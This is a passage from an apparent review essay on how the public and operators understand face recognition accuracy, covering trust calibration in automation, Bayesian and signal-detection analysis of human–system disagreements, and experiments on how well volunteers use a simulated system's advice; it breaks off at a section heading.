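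Approval can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Ritchie and Gray report that in 2026 nearly 80 per cent of people were comfortable with police using face recognition to search for people on a watchlist, about the same as in 2020. But trust in the police to use the technology responsibly fell from 63 to about 55 per cent, even though the software improved a great deal in those six years. Part of the fall may come from a change of sample, because the later survey left out Scotland and Northern Ireland.

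People who think face recognition is accurate are more likely to approve of it. In the ICO survey, 83 per cent of those who thought the technology accurate were comfortable with police use, compared with 30 per cent of those who thought it inaccurate. The influence could run either way, since knowing how good the software is might make people approve of it more, but people who like the idea of police catching more burglars could just as well be assuming that the equipment works.

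### What people know about particular limits

Nobody seems to have given the public a scored test of knowledge about face recognition. Such a test might ask whether the software can tell identical twins apart, whether it can match a photograph taken ten years ago, and how blurred a picture it can handle. The answer about twins could easily be marked using the National Physical Laboratory's results. A fair question about ageing or blur would have to name the system and describe the pictures.

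*Do They Understand What They Are Using?* (2024) comes nearest to such a test. Its researchers surveyed people in two rounds, asking them to explain in their own words what biometrics are and how they work. Across both rounds, 82 people showed gaps in their knowledge. Of these, 33 said they had no idea, and the others described something else, such as "How and why we behave as we do". This is partly a matter of vocabulary. In one of the ICO's focus groups, a participant who knew about face recognition said of the word "biometric", "I didn't know it were called that". Someone who can't define biometrics may still know that a dark, blurry photograph is hard to match.

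Some surveys that appear to measure knowledge measure something else. The Home Office questionnaire is meant to find out the public's "level of understanding", but it tells people that "This section is not a test" and asks only how much they have heard or read. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* found large gaps in what more than 2,000 adults knew in June 2025, but its questions were about the law. *The landscape of facial processing applications* cites a survey of 4,109 UK adults as evidence that the public knows little about the technology's accuracy and limits. This appears to be the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 survey. The questions that the ICO reproduces from it asked which uses people were aware of and how comfortable they felt, which doesn't show whether they knew any error rates. Experimenters have asked volunteers to estimate the accuracy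 of people and software, as in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, but that doesn't test whether they know which pictures cause errors.

Focus groups give a better idea of which particular limits people know about, but they involve few people. Before their survey, Ritchie and colleagues held six focus groups between May and July 2019, with 58 people in total, in the UK, Australia and China. Participants in all three countries worried, correctly, that the software would confuse people who look alike, such as twins, and that it would work badly with poor CCTV. They also thought that make-up, a new hairstyle or a disguise might defeat it. This is less clear, because NEC's software coped well in the street with volunteers who were free to wear hats and sunglasses.

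Some participants knew more than the survey questions would have revealed. People in the Chinese groups pointed out that a system's success depends on the photographs used to train it. In the UK and Australia, people raised racial bias before the moderator did. But some people in the UK groups mistakenly believed that all CCTV is poor, even though the groups met in Lincoln, which had installed high-quality cameras the year before.

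In every group, somebody confused searching a database with checking one face against one photograph, even though the moderators had explained the difference. This is probably the most important mistake participants made in the study, because the same false-match rate has very different consequences in the two tasks.

Little is known about jurors, who may have to weigh a face match as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a planned experiment at a university in Texas. Participants would read a trial transcript in which the main evidence was an eyewitness, face recognition or physical evidence other than a face, and then give a verdict. The abstract gives no results, and no completed study of this kind has been found. The experiment would show how far such evidence persuades people, but not whether they understand its error rate.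 In the 2020 survey, 83 per cent agreed with using face recognition in court alongside other evidence to secure a conviction, and far fewer agreed with using it alone. People can sensibly hold that view without knowing how the software works.

The public's answers are also no substitute for those of police or border officers. Before their survey, Ritchie and colleagues consulted a professional group, and three of the 26 people who replied worked for the police or forensic services. But they asked this group only which topics it would like to see covered.

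### Where old beliefs come from

Some of the figures people quote about face recognition are out of date, and one of the most famous comes from a study that didn't test face recognition. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. The error rate was as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, but only 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. People often cite these numbers as evidence of how frequently face recognition misidentifies Black women.

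Classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks. A gender classifier takes one photograph and chooses between two labels, so random guessing would be right half the time. Software that misclassified a woman as a man could still match her to her passport photograph, because matching depends on how similar the two pictures are. An error rate of 34.7 per cent in gender classification therefore can't be converted into an error rate in face matching.

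Even specialists can blur the distinction between face recognition and gender classification. Ritchie and Gray's public article on the accuracy of face recognition mentions "a 2018 study" in which error rates for darker-skinned women were 40 times higher than for white men. They don't name the study, but the date and ratio fit *Gender Shades*, which reported error rates of 34.7 and 0.8 per cent, a ratio of about 43. Ritchie's 2021 paper correctly describes those figures as errors in gender classification. The public seems able to distinguish the tasks when asked about each separately. In Pew's survey, 73 per cent thought the technology effective at identifying individuals, but only 63 per cent thought it effective at judging gender and 61 per cent at judging race.

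Concern about bias is still reasonable for some systems in use, even though *Gender Shades* is the wrong evidence for it. NIST's 2019 tests did measure face recognition, and some algorithms falsely matched non-white faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group that campaigns on the issue, complained that police had known for over a year about bias in the software that searches the Police National Database.

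People say that films and television have also shaped their beliefs. Some participants in the 2019 UK and Australian focus groups doubted that face recognition was real, because they had only seen it on screen. In the ICO's groups six years later, people mentioned James Bond, *Mission: Impossible* and *Minority Report*, and one said of a British crime drama, "I've watched way too much Silent Witness. That's how I know all this." Fiction could push beliefs in either direction, since thrillers usually show a computer identifying someone within seconds, while dystopian films give the impression that cameras follow everybody everywhere.

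News coverage probably matters too. Participants in the UK and Australia said they had seen negative reports about their own country's use of the technology, while those in China had not. The Chinese participants talked instead about paying with their faces and getting into university accommodation. The Chinese and Australian participants tended to think the systems were accurate, while the British participants were more doubtful. This is only a hint that news coverage affected their views, because there were just two groups in each country and the Australians thought the systems were accurate despite the bad press. Social media may now matter more than newspapers. Among the 422 people in the Home Office survey who had heard of police using face recognition in their area, 49 per cent had seen something about it on social media and 29 per cent had read a newspaper article.

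Phones may be a stronger influence than any of these. In the ICO survey, 92 per cent had heard of face recognition being used to unlock phones, more than for any other use. A phone compares its owner's face, seen close up and usually from the front, with a stored template of that face. People can learn very little from its daily success about whether police software can find a stranger in a national database from a doorbell picture. Nobody has measured how many people judge police software by their phones, but the confusion in the focus groups suggests that some do.

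### Whether people underestimate the software

Ritchie and Gray argue that the accuracy of face recognition keeps changing and that people's awareness of it "is not always up to date". The surveys partly support this. Only half the people in the UK in 2020 thought the software was accurate across changes in appearance, and only 32 per cent in the Home Office survey chose being more accurate than police officers as a benefit. Both figures look low, given how badly most people match unfamiliar faces and how well the best software does with good photographs.

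But these are weak grounds for saying that the public underestimates the technology. The questions are vaguely worded, and nobody has published answers to the same question about accuracy from before and after the recent improvements. Ritchie and Gray's article compares comfort and trust in 2020 and 2026, but not perceived accuracy. Beliefs about accuracy may have lagged behind the software, kept up with it or overtaken it.

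People also seem to overlook the technology's limits. When Ritchie and colleagues asked whether it is equally accurate with people of different ethnicities, 49 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of people in the UK said yes. The survey took place within weeks of NIST's report of large differences between groups. "Yes" was true of some systems, but the question didn't name one, so "I don't know" was the better answer. About 36 per cent of Australians gave it. In the ICO's 2025 survey, 49 per cent agreed that the technology works less well for some groups and may lead to false matches. The two surveys asked different questions, so this doesn't prove that awareness has grown. Black respondents were more than twice as likely as white ones to agree strongly, and white respondents were three times as likely to say they weren't sure or to decline to answer.

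Some people also believe face recognition can do things other than compare faces. In *U.S. Adult Perspectives*, about half of those who answered thought it was at least somewhat effective at detecting emotions, and about half thought the same about diagnosing medical conditions. They may have been thinking of other kinds of software, but people who believe face recognition can diagnose illness are unlikely to have a clear idea of what a similarity score means.

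People may overestimate the human check as well. In the ICO survey, 81 per cent agreed that police officers should manually review matches. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it protects people only if the officer can spot a false match, and even passport officers miss some. One participant in the ICO's group of former offenders also couldn't imagine an officer overruling the software, and expected the officer to say, "we'll just arrest them to be sure".

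The same people could be underestimating the software in one situation and overestimating it in another. Someone who thinks that face recognition in general is "fairly accurate" is too pessimistic about a good current system working with a sharp passport photograph, and may be far too optimistic about matching a dark, tilted picture to an old custody photograph. The survey answers fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because no survey has asked the same people to judge good and bad pictures separately.

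## How much weight the system's advice deserves

People relied too much or too little on automation long before face recognition worked well. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and warned that misuse can lead people to stop monitoring a machine.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" traces much disuse, or neglect of automation, to false alarms. These are common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the thing it detects is. A street camera that gives nine correct alerts and ten false ones is an example. An officer who has chased ten innocent people in a day may start ignoring every alert.

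Parasuraman and Riley also blamed designers and managers, who sometimes automate part of a job without considering how well people will do the rest. A passport office would make this mistake if it had its staff review a search system's lists of very similar faces without checking that they could tell such faces apart.

### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour. An operator's knowledge of a face recognition system belongs at the start of this chain, so it may not affect what the operator does, for example if there is no time to consult the software.

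Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See link too little trust to disuse and too much trust to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours.

Good average calibration isn't enough, because a system's accuracy varies from one case to the next. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows such changes. Suppose a system is right 99 per cent of the time with passport photographs and 60 per cent with doorbell pictures. An officer who expects 85 per cent from the first and 80 per cent from the second has poor resolution, and will trust the system too little with passport photographs and too much with doorbell pictures. Lee and See also use "specificity" for how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. People in the focus groups who confused a database search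 with a one-to-one check would probably have trouble trusting the two functions differently.

People who trust automation can still be good at catching its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they say this needs more research.

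Reliance also depends on how good people think they are at the task. John Lee and Neville Moray argued in 1994 that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. The idea grew out of experiments in Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could switch between automatic and manual control. A statistical model based on the operators' trust, self-confidence and individual leanings explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers.

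*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* applies this measure to face matching by subtracting people's confidence in themselves from their trust in the system. The comparison with the plant is imperfect. A plant operator can see the results of a bad setting, but a passport officer rarely finds out about a missed impostor and may therefore misjudge their own ability for years.

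An operator can also misjudge how accurate the system is or how accurate they would be without it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists wrong estimates of the usefulness of the automated and manual options among the causes of both misuse and disuse. A person who knows the system's error rate exactly but greatly overrates their own ability to recognize faces will still overrule the system too often.

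### Working out a disagreement

Suppose an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time decides that two photographs show different people, but a system that is right 99 per cent of the time reports a match. For simplicity, assume that half of all pairs are match pairs, that the operator and the system each err equally often on match and mismatch pairs, and that their errors are independent.

The system reports a match for 99 per cent of match pairs and 1 per cent of mismatch pairs, so its report favours "same" by 99 to 1. The operator answers "different" for 80 per cent of mismatch pairs and 20 per cent of match pairs, so that answer favours "different" by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies these ratios by the odds before anyone looked:

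odds of "same" = 1 × 99 × ¼ = 99 to 4.

That makes the chance of a match 99/103, or about 96 per cent. The operator should answer "same" even though the faces look different.

Now suppose the operator believes the system is only 80 per cent accurate. The match report then seems to favour "same" by just 4 to 1, which cancels the operator's own judgement and leaves an even chance. The operator no longer sees any reason to follow the advice, even though the photographs and the software are unchanged.

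Most pairs at a passport desk are matches because most travellers are honest. Mueller and colleagues imitated this in their experiment by making only one pair in ten a mismatch. If 90 per cent of pairs are matches, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and the chance of a match rises to 99.6 per cent. The operator who underrates the system now puts the chance at 90 per cent and should also answer "same". The table also covers the opposite disagreement.

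| Share of match pairs | System | Operator | Chance of a match if the system is 99% accurate | Chance of a match if the system is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same | Different | 96% | 50% |
| 90% | Same | Different | 99.6% | 90% |
| 50% | Different | Same | 4% | 50% |
| 90% | Different | Same | 27% | 90% |

The mistaken belief does most harm in the last row. If the system is 99 per cent accurate, the traveller is probably an impostor, but an operator who thinks it is 80 per cent accurate will conclude that there is a 90 per cent chance the traveller is honest. Even an operator who thinks it is 95 per cent accurate will conclude that the traveller is probably honest. The system has to be right more than 36 times in 37, or about 97.3 per cent of the time, before the operator should accept its answer of "different" after judging the faces to be the same.

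Sometimes the less probable answer is the one to act on. If only one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, the chance that the disagreement in the last row involves an impostor falls to 2.4 per cent. That is still 24 times the usual risk, so it makes sense to ask the traveller a few questions.

Real systems usually make one error more often than the other. A gate that only just met the Frontex limits would falsely match 0.1 per cent of mismatch pairs and miss 5 per cent of match pairs. Its match reports would favour "same" by 950 to 1, but its refusals would favour "different" by only about 20 to 1. If 90 per cent of pairs were matches, an operator who saw a match after a refusal would be right to trust their own judgement, since the chance of a match would be 64 per cent. An operator who knew only that the gate was "97 per cent accurate" couldn't work this out.

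The operator's 80 per cent accuracy is also an average over easy and hard pairs. The software sometimes matches a man to a woman, and an operator who rejects such a pair has much stronger evidence than the average odds of 4 to 1. If people are right 99.9 per cent of the time when they are that sure, there is only a 9 per cent chance that the pair is a match, even when a system that is 99 per cent accurate reports one. Using the system's advice well therefore includes knowing when to overrule it.

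### When both make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the system's, so it is wrong when people and software find the same pairs hard. For pairs of different people, independence means the operator is as likely to spot the difference when the system has missed it as when the system has caught it. This is unlikely to hold for lookalikes.

Suppose the operator is right on 80 per cent of mismatch pairs overall, but on only half of those that the system wrongly reports as matches. When the operator and the system both answer "same", the odds of a match would be about 158 to 1. An operator who assumed that their errors were independent of the system's would put the odds at 396 to 1, so a false match would be two and a half times as likely as the operator thought. The operator's objections would also deserve less weight. When the system reports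 a match and the operator disagrees, the odds of a match would be about 40 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 if the errors were independent.

A database search makes this problem worse because it selects lookalikes. In the passport-search experiment by White and colleagues, people did even worse with photographs of children than of adults, making errors on more than 60 per cent of the children's lists. An operator's score on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much their judgement adds once an algorithm has picked the candidates. Correcting the calculation properly requires testing the operator on the pairs that the particular system gets wrong.

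### Sensitivity and response bias

Even on ordinary pairs, two people who are both right 80 per cent of the time can make different errors. One might accept too many impostors, while the other might reject too many honest travellers. Baker, Mondloch and colleagues note in *A criterion-placement theory of face matching* that people's accuracy on match pairs seems to be separable from their accuracy on mismatch pairs. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, therefore gives each person two numbers.

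Let *H* be the share of match pairs that a person calls "same", and *F* the share of mismatch pairs that the person also calls "same". The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well a person tells match pairs from mismatch pairs. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. Response bias (*c*) measures how inclined the person is to give one answer whatever the pair, and a negative *c* means a leaning towards "same".

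The Sydney passport officers accepted 94 per cent of valid photographs and 14 per cent of fraudulent ones. Treating them as a single person gives a *d′* of about 2.6 and a *c* of about −0.24, so they leaned slightly towards accepting people. In the worked example, the operator has a *d′* of 1.7 and the system has a *d′* of 4.7, and neither is biased towards accepting or rejecting people.

Advice can change an operator's bias or their ability to tell faces apart. A match report that only makes them readier to answer "same" shifts their bias, not that ability. This can still make their final decisions more accurate if the system is good and the shift is the right size.

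### How well people combine the two judgements

Comparing people's results with those of fixed rules shows how good their use of advice is. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe seven such rules. The best one takes a weighted average of the person's evidence and the system's, with weights proportional to their sensitivities. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is

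*d′* = √(*d′*²person + *d′*²system).

This is always higher than the sensitivity of the better partner alone, so under ideal weighting even a weak judge helps a little.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) provides realistic numbers for trying out the rules. In two of its five experiments, 101 people averaged 75.8 per cent correct alone and then worked with a simulated system that was right 97.6 per cent of the time. The table shows each rule's result for one person and one system with those scores, assuming no bias, independent errors and equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs.

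| Rule | What happens | *d′* | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the evidence, giving the better judge more weight | 4.2 | 98.2% |
| Contingent criterion | The person needs less evidence for "same" after a match report and more after a refusal, by the ideal amount | 4.0 | 97.6% |
| Best decides | The better judge always decides | 4.0 | 97.6% |
| Uniform weighting | Average the evidence with equal weights | 3.8 | 97.1% |
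| Probability matching | The person defers to the system as often as it is right, here 97.6% of the time | 3.8 | 97.1% |
| Either is enough | The answer is "same" if either judge thinks so | 3.2 | 86.7% |
| Coin flip | A coin toss settles every disagreement | 2.2 | 86.7% |

The people in those two experiments averaged 85.0 per cent accuracy with the system's help, which was better than they had done alone but slightly worse than if they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with it. Copying all the system's answers would have given them 97.6 per cent.

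Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data from all five experiments with a model that estimates sensitivity, and compared the results with a range of rules for joint decisions. People's use of the system came closest to the least efficient rules tested, and the researchers called it "highly inefficient".

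The weakness also appears outside face recognition. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The participants' results again came closest to the two least efficient rules, and they did about as well when the aid gave only a verdict as when it also gave the strength of the evidence.

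People can produce a result near the coin-flip rule without deciding at random. The average could come from a group in which some people nearly always defer and others hardly ever do. It is also roughly what one would expect from people who think the system is no better than they are, since either side of a disagreement would then seem equally likely to be right. If that were the explanation, knowing the system's accuracy would matter a great deal. But Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, note that participants in such studies knew beforehand how accurate the system was, and that people sometimes overrule correct advice even when they know the system is generally better. Ignorance of its overall accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

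### Letting a formula combine the judgements

Another way to avoid bad weighting is to have a formula, rather than the person, combine the person's judgement with the system's. In this approach, called statistical fusion, the person rates each pair without seeing the system's answer, so they can't be swayed by it or overrule it. The usual method rescales the system's scores to fit the human rating scale, then takes a simple average.

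In 2018, Phillips and colleagues tested examiners and networks on 20 difficult pairs of faces. The median examiner scored 0.93 alone, and the best network scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged each examiner's ratings with that network's, the median rose to 1.0, which was higher than when they averaged the ratings of two examiners. Without a network, they had to combine the ratings of four examiners to reach the same median.

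The partner's quality mattered. Two weaker networks, with scores of 0.85 and 0.76, each helped an examiner about as much as a second examiner did. The weakest, at 0.68, didn't help. Adding the second-best network to an examiner already paired with the best one didn't help either.

The median of 1.0 is less impressive than it sounds because the test was small. The score comes from comparing each of the 12 match pairs with each of the 8 mismatch pairs, which gives only 96 comparisons. The best network got just four of them in the wrong order, so correcting those four was enough for a perfect score. The examiners also had three months to complete the test, while a border officer has seconds to decide.

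Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied when such averaging helps. They used the answers of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had spent up to 30 seconds on each of 84 pairs of faces. They paired each person with a neural network from 2015 that scored 0.947, and defined the benefit as the combined score minus the higher of the two individual scores.

The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the person and the network grew. The correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that the points fell exactly on a straight downward line. The same pattern held, slightly less tightly, when the ratings of two people were averaged. Everyone who was more accurate than the network gained from the partnership, as did many people who were less accurate, up to a gap of about 0.092. Someone who scored 0.855 could therefore improve the results of a network that scored 0.947.

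When the researchers averaged each person's answers with the network's, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the network alone, and the lowest scored 0.874. Most people who scored more than 0.092 below the network made the result worse. The researchers then averaged in only the people within that margin and used the network's answers alone for the rest. This raised the mean score slightly, from 0.962 to 0.969, and by design no result fell below the network's own.

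On the 20-pair test, which 184 people answered, the permissible gap was wider, at 0.188. Averaging everyone's answers with the network's gave a mean accuracy of 0.944, below the network's own 0.958. Combining them selectively raised the mean to 0.975. Always adding a human opinion can therefore reduce average accuracy, even when people don't see the machine's advice and so can't misjudge it.

The exact cut-offs deserve less confidence than the general pattern. The researchers found the best cut-off by trying different values on the same people whose results they reported, so it might work less well for a new group. Their networks date from 2015 and 2017, and the best current systems leave much less room for improvement on good photographs.

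The limit on the gap results largely from simple averaging, which gives a weak judge as much weight as a strong one. Under the uniform weighting rule, combined sensitivity is the sum of the two *d′* values divided by √2, so a person helps only if their *d′* is at least 41 per cent of the system's. For the 20-pair test, the rule predicts a minimum score of about 0.76, close to the observed 0.77. For the other test, it predicts about 0.75, well below the observed 0.855. Shared errors may explain the difference, because judges who make the same mistakes gain less from averaging. Ideal weights would remove most of the harm from weak judges, but setting them requires knowing how accurate each person and system is and how often they make the same mistakes.

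A passport-gate system that only just met the Frontex limits would have a *d′* of about 4.7. The 41 per cent rule suggests that a person would need to be right about 84 per cent of the time to improve on it by simple averaging. The general population's average on the Glasgow test is slightly lower, at 81.3 per cent. Hardly anyone could improve on the best systems this way when the photographs are sharp. With the worst pictures, people may match or outperform the systems, so a police force that wanted to use fusion would have to test both its officers and its software on the kind of images it searches with.

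## Experiments that tell people how accurate the system is

In experiments, volunteers who were told how accurate a face recognition system was still did worse, on average, than they would have by copying its answers. The figure was usually given in the instructions. If people overrule a good system because they underrate it, telling them its accuracy should be an easy remedy. The volunteers were members of the public, not operators, so the results are only indirect evidence about border or police officers.

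### Five experiments with a simulated system

Carragher and Hancock recruited people in the UK through a website that pays research participants, and analysed the answers of 608. The test had 168 difficult pairs of faces, half of them two photos of the same person. Everyone judged 84 pairs alone. For the other 84, most people saw "Computer says:" under the question, followed by "same" or "different". Control groups saw "offline" there instead and got no help.

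A neural network from the University of Surrey had judged all 168 pairs correctly, which left no errors for people to catch. In most of the experiments, Carragher and Hancock therefore reversed its answers on the pairs that scored closest to its threshold, since a slightly weaker network would probably get those wrong first. This made the errors more realistic than in earlier work. Both Fysh and Bindemann and Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had used labels that did not come from a real system.

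In four of the five experiments, Carragher and Hancock told people exactly how often the system would be right, and reminded them before the second half. They also excluded people whose answers at the end showed they had forgotten the figure. Each row of the table describes a group of 38 to 53 people.

| System | What people heard about it | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
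| Strong, verdicts only | Exact accuracy | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Strong, verdicts and scores | Exact accuracy | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Slightly weaker | Exact accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Slightly weaker | Right on "most" pairs | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Very weak | Exact accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Very weak | Right on "most" pairs | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Errors on easy pairs | Exact accuracy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
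| Errors on hard pairs | Exact accuracy | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group with a good system improved, by 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points, but still did 7 to 14 points worse than its system would have done alone. The control groups barely changed.

Under-reliance caused most of the shortfall. The strong system made two errors in 84 pairs, and the people who used it were told twice that it was right 97.6 per cent of the time. Yet they gave more than 12 wrong final answers on average. Even if they accepted both errors, they must have overruled an average of at least ten correct answers.

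The same people also followed some of the system's bad advice. In the first experiment, accuracy on mismatch pairs fell by 15 points when the system wrongly called them matches, and accuracy on match pairs fell by 5 points when it wrongly called them mismatches. Those averages come from only four pairs of faces, so the sizes of the drops are rough estimates.

Correct advice helped people most on the pairs of faces they found hardest. They may have deferred to the system when they felt unsure, which would be sensible, but hard pairs also leave more room for improvement.

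In the last experiment, Carragher and Hancock tried to make the person's job as easy as possible by having one version of the system make its eight errors on pairs that 89 to 99 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. They expected people to spot these errors, accept the system's other answers and score higher than it did. Correcting all eight errors would have added nearly ten points to the system's score, but a person who also overruled eight correct answers would gain nothing. The group scored 7.6 points below the system. On the easy pairs that the system mislabelled, they did worse than people had done without help.

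The instructions may partly explain why people overruled the system. Carragher and Hancock told them to correct it whenever they thought it was wrong, and someone paid £2.50 to judge faces might feel that copying a computer isn't what they were paid to do. But a supervisor at a passport gate has much the same instructions, so the result is still relevant to real work.

### Stating the figure or withholding it

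Two of the experiments differed only in what people heard about the system's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock gave the exact figure in one, and in the other said only that the system would be right on "most" pairs. They expected people who knew the figure to make better use of the good system and to resist the very weak one.

Knowing how accurate the system was made no detectable difference. With the good system, the informed group improved by 7.4 points and the uninformed group by 7.0. The groups were small enough that a benefit of three or four points could have gone unnoticed, but the informed group would have needed another nine points to match the system.

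The results for the very weak system are more encouraging. People who used it were at most one percentage point less accurate than they had been alone, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The system was wrong on 38 of the 84 pairs, so following it often should have made them much less accurate. If their errors had been independent of the system's, adopting its answer in a third of disagreements would have lowered their accuracy by six or seven percentage points. A similar calculation suggests that people adopted the answer of the system that was 92.9 per cent accurate in about four disagreements out of ten.

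People can apparently tell a good system from a terrible one without being told how accurate it is. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people notice when the system fails on pairs they find easy. That is plausible when the system makes 38 errors in 84 pairs, but an operator whose system makes one error in several thousand comparisons would have very few chances to learn this way.

The uninformed group had heard that the system was usually right and lacked only the exact figure, so this comparison doesn't show that knowledge is useless. Carragher and Hancock also ran the two experiments separately rather than randomly assigning people to hear the figure. Even so, the comparison is the most direct evidence on whether stating a good system's accuracy makes people use it better, and it suggests that the number adds little.

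### What people believed after hearing it

One possible reason is that people didn't believe the figure. After the first two experiments, Carragher and Hancock questioned the 101 people who had used the 97.6 per cent system. They later published an analysis with Daniel Sturman in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*.

Twenty-nine of the 101 people thought they were better at matching faces than "a computer system". Their accuracy had risen by 6.6 points with help, compared with 10.2 points for the other 72. A person would have needed to judge 82 of 84 pairs correctly to match the system in the experiment, and the average person working alone got about 64 right. But the question didn't name that system, so some of the 29 may have had a worse one in mind.

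The researchers also asked whose help people would choose if they did the task again. The 50 who chose a computer had improved by 12.9 points, and the 51 who chose another person had improved by 5.6. People answered after the task, so using the system could have shaped their preference.

Participants also estimated the accuracy of "the best facial recognition system in the world". Neither paper reports the average answer, which would have helped to show whether people doubted face recognition in general or only the system in the experiment.

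For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 160 Americans and used an easier test, with 40 pairs to judge alone and 40 with help. They told participants several times that the system would be right on 95 per cent of pairs, and showed them three examples of its answers, one of them wrong. Before the second half, they asked participants to estimate three accuracies.

| | Average estimate | Actual |
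|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy without help | 64.2% | 82.2% |
| The system's accuracy | 88.0% | 95.0% |
| Own accuracy with the system's help | 81.5% | 91.3% |

On average, participants estimated the system's accuracy at 88 per cent, below the stated 95. Poor memory can't explain the difference, because the researchers excluded anyone who later failed to pick 95 over 55 as the stated figure. The median estimate was 95, so at least half the participants repeated the stated figure or went slightly above it. The average was lower because a minority didn't accept that figure, including one person who estimated 19 per cent.

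People underrated the system's accuracy, and underrated their own by even more. On average, they put their own accuracy at 64 per cent and the system's at 88 per cent, a gap of 24 points, when the true gap was about 13. Overconfidence in their general ability therefore can't explain why the typical volunteer overruled the system. Anyone who held those two average beliefs should have expected the system to be right in about four out of five disagreements.

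In the third estimate, 127 of the 160 people predicted that they would score below 95 per cent, although they could have reached that score by copying the system's answers. Only 12 expected to do better. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock suggest that people may have known they would overrule correct answers, or may have ignored the stated accuracy when they thought about individual pairs. Some people could also have misunderstood the question and left out the answers they expected to copy.

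### How much they relied on it

With the system's help, the 160 people cut their error rate by half, from 17.8 to 8.7 per cent. The published averages imply that each person overruled roughly 2.6 of the system's 38 correct answers and accepted 0.9 of its two wrong ones. People therefore made about three times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice.

Converted to rates, the same numbers show that people rejected about 7 per cent of the system's correct advice and accepted about 45 per cent of its incorrect advice. Telling them to trust the system more, or less, would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

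Fifteen people got every pair right with the system's help, and 22 made one error. Another 37 matched the system's 95 per cent, but only eight of them did so by accepting all its answers. Another eight of the 37 corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two of its correct answers. The remaining 86 people, slightly more than half of the total, did worse than the system.

The 74 people who at least equalled the system had also scored higher without its help, averaging 85.7 per cent against 79.2 for the rest. This suggests that some people might work well as a check on the system, but the test was easier than the researchers intended. These volunteers averaged 82.2 per cent without help, while people in an earlier study averaged 76.4 on the same test. Fewer people would probably equal the system on harder photographs.

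### Who improved most

To compare people who started at different levels, the researchers measured how much of the available improvement each person achieved:

improvement = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (100 − accuracy alone).

Someone who went from 26 to 33 correct out of 40 achieved half of the possible improvement. The median was 55.6 per cent of the possible improvement. The mean was lower, at 42.7 per cent, because a skilled person who does badly in the second half can get a very low score. The lowest score was −300 per cent, from someone who made four times as many errors with help as without it.

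People also rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, each from 0 to 10. Relative trust, meaning trust minus self-confidence, correlated modestly with improvement, at 0.32, and accounted for about a tenth of the variation in improvement between people. Trust alone correlated at only 0.18, and self-confidence alone at −0.17.

The 30 people who said they didn't trust the system to help them had a median gain of 6.25 points, compared with 10 points for the 130 who trusted it. Among people who thought they were better than the system, the median improvement was 22 per cent of what was possible, compared with 60 per cent among people who thought the system was better. These two groups had done about equally well alone, so skill doesn't account for the difference. Self-confidence was also almost unrelated to how well people did without help.

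However, more trust didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. On the two pairs the system got wrong, people who trusted it and people who didn't both averaged about 1.6 correct without advice. When they saw its wrong answers, the distrustful group averaged 1.33 and the trusting group 1.06. With only two such pairs per person, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that trusting people followed both good and bad advice more readily. That raised their overall accuracy because 38 of the system's 40 answers were correct.

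### Answering twice

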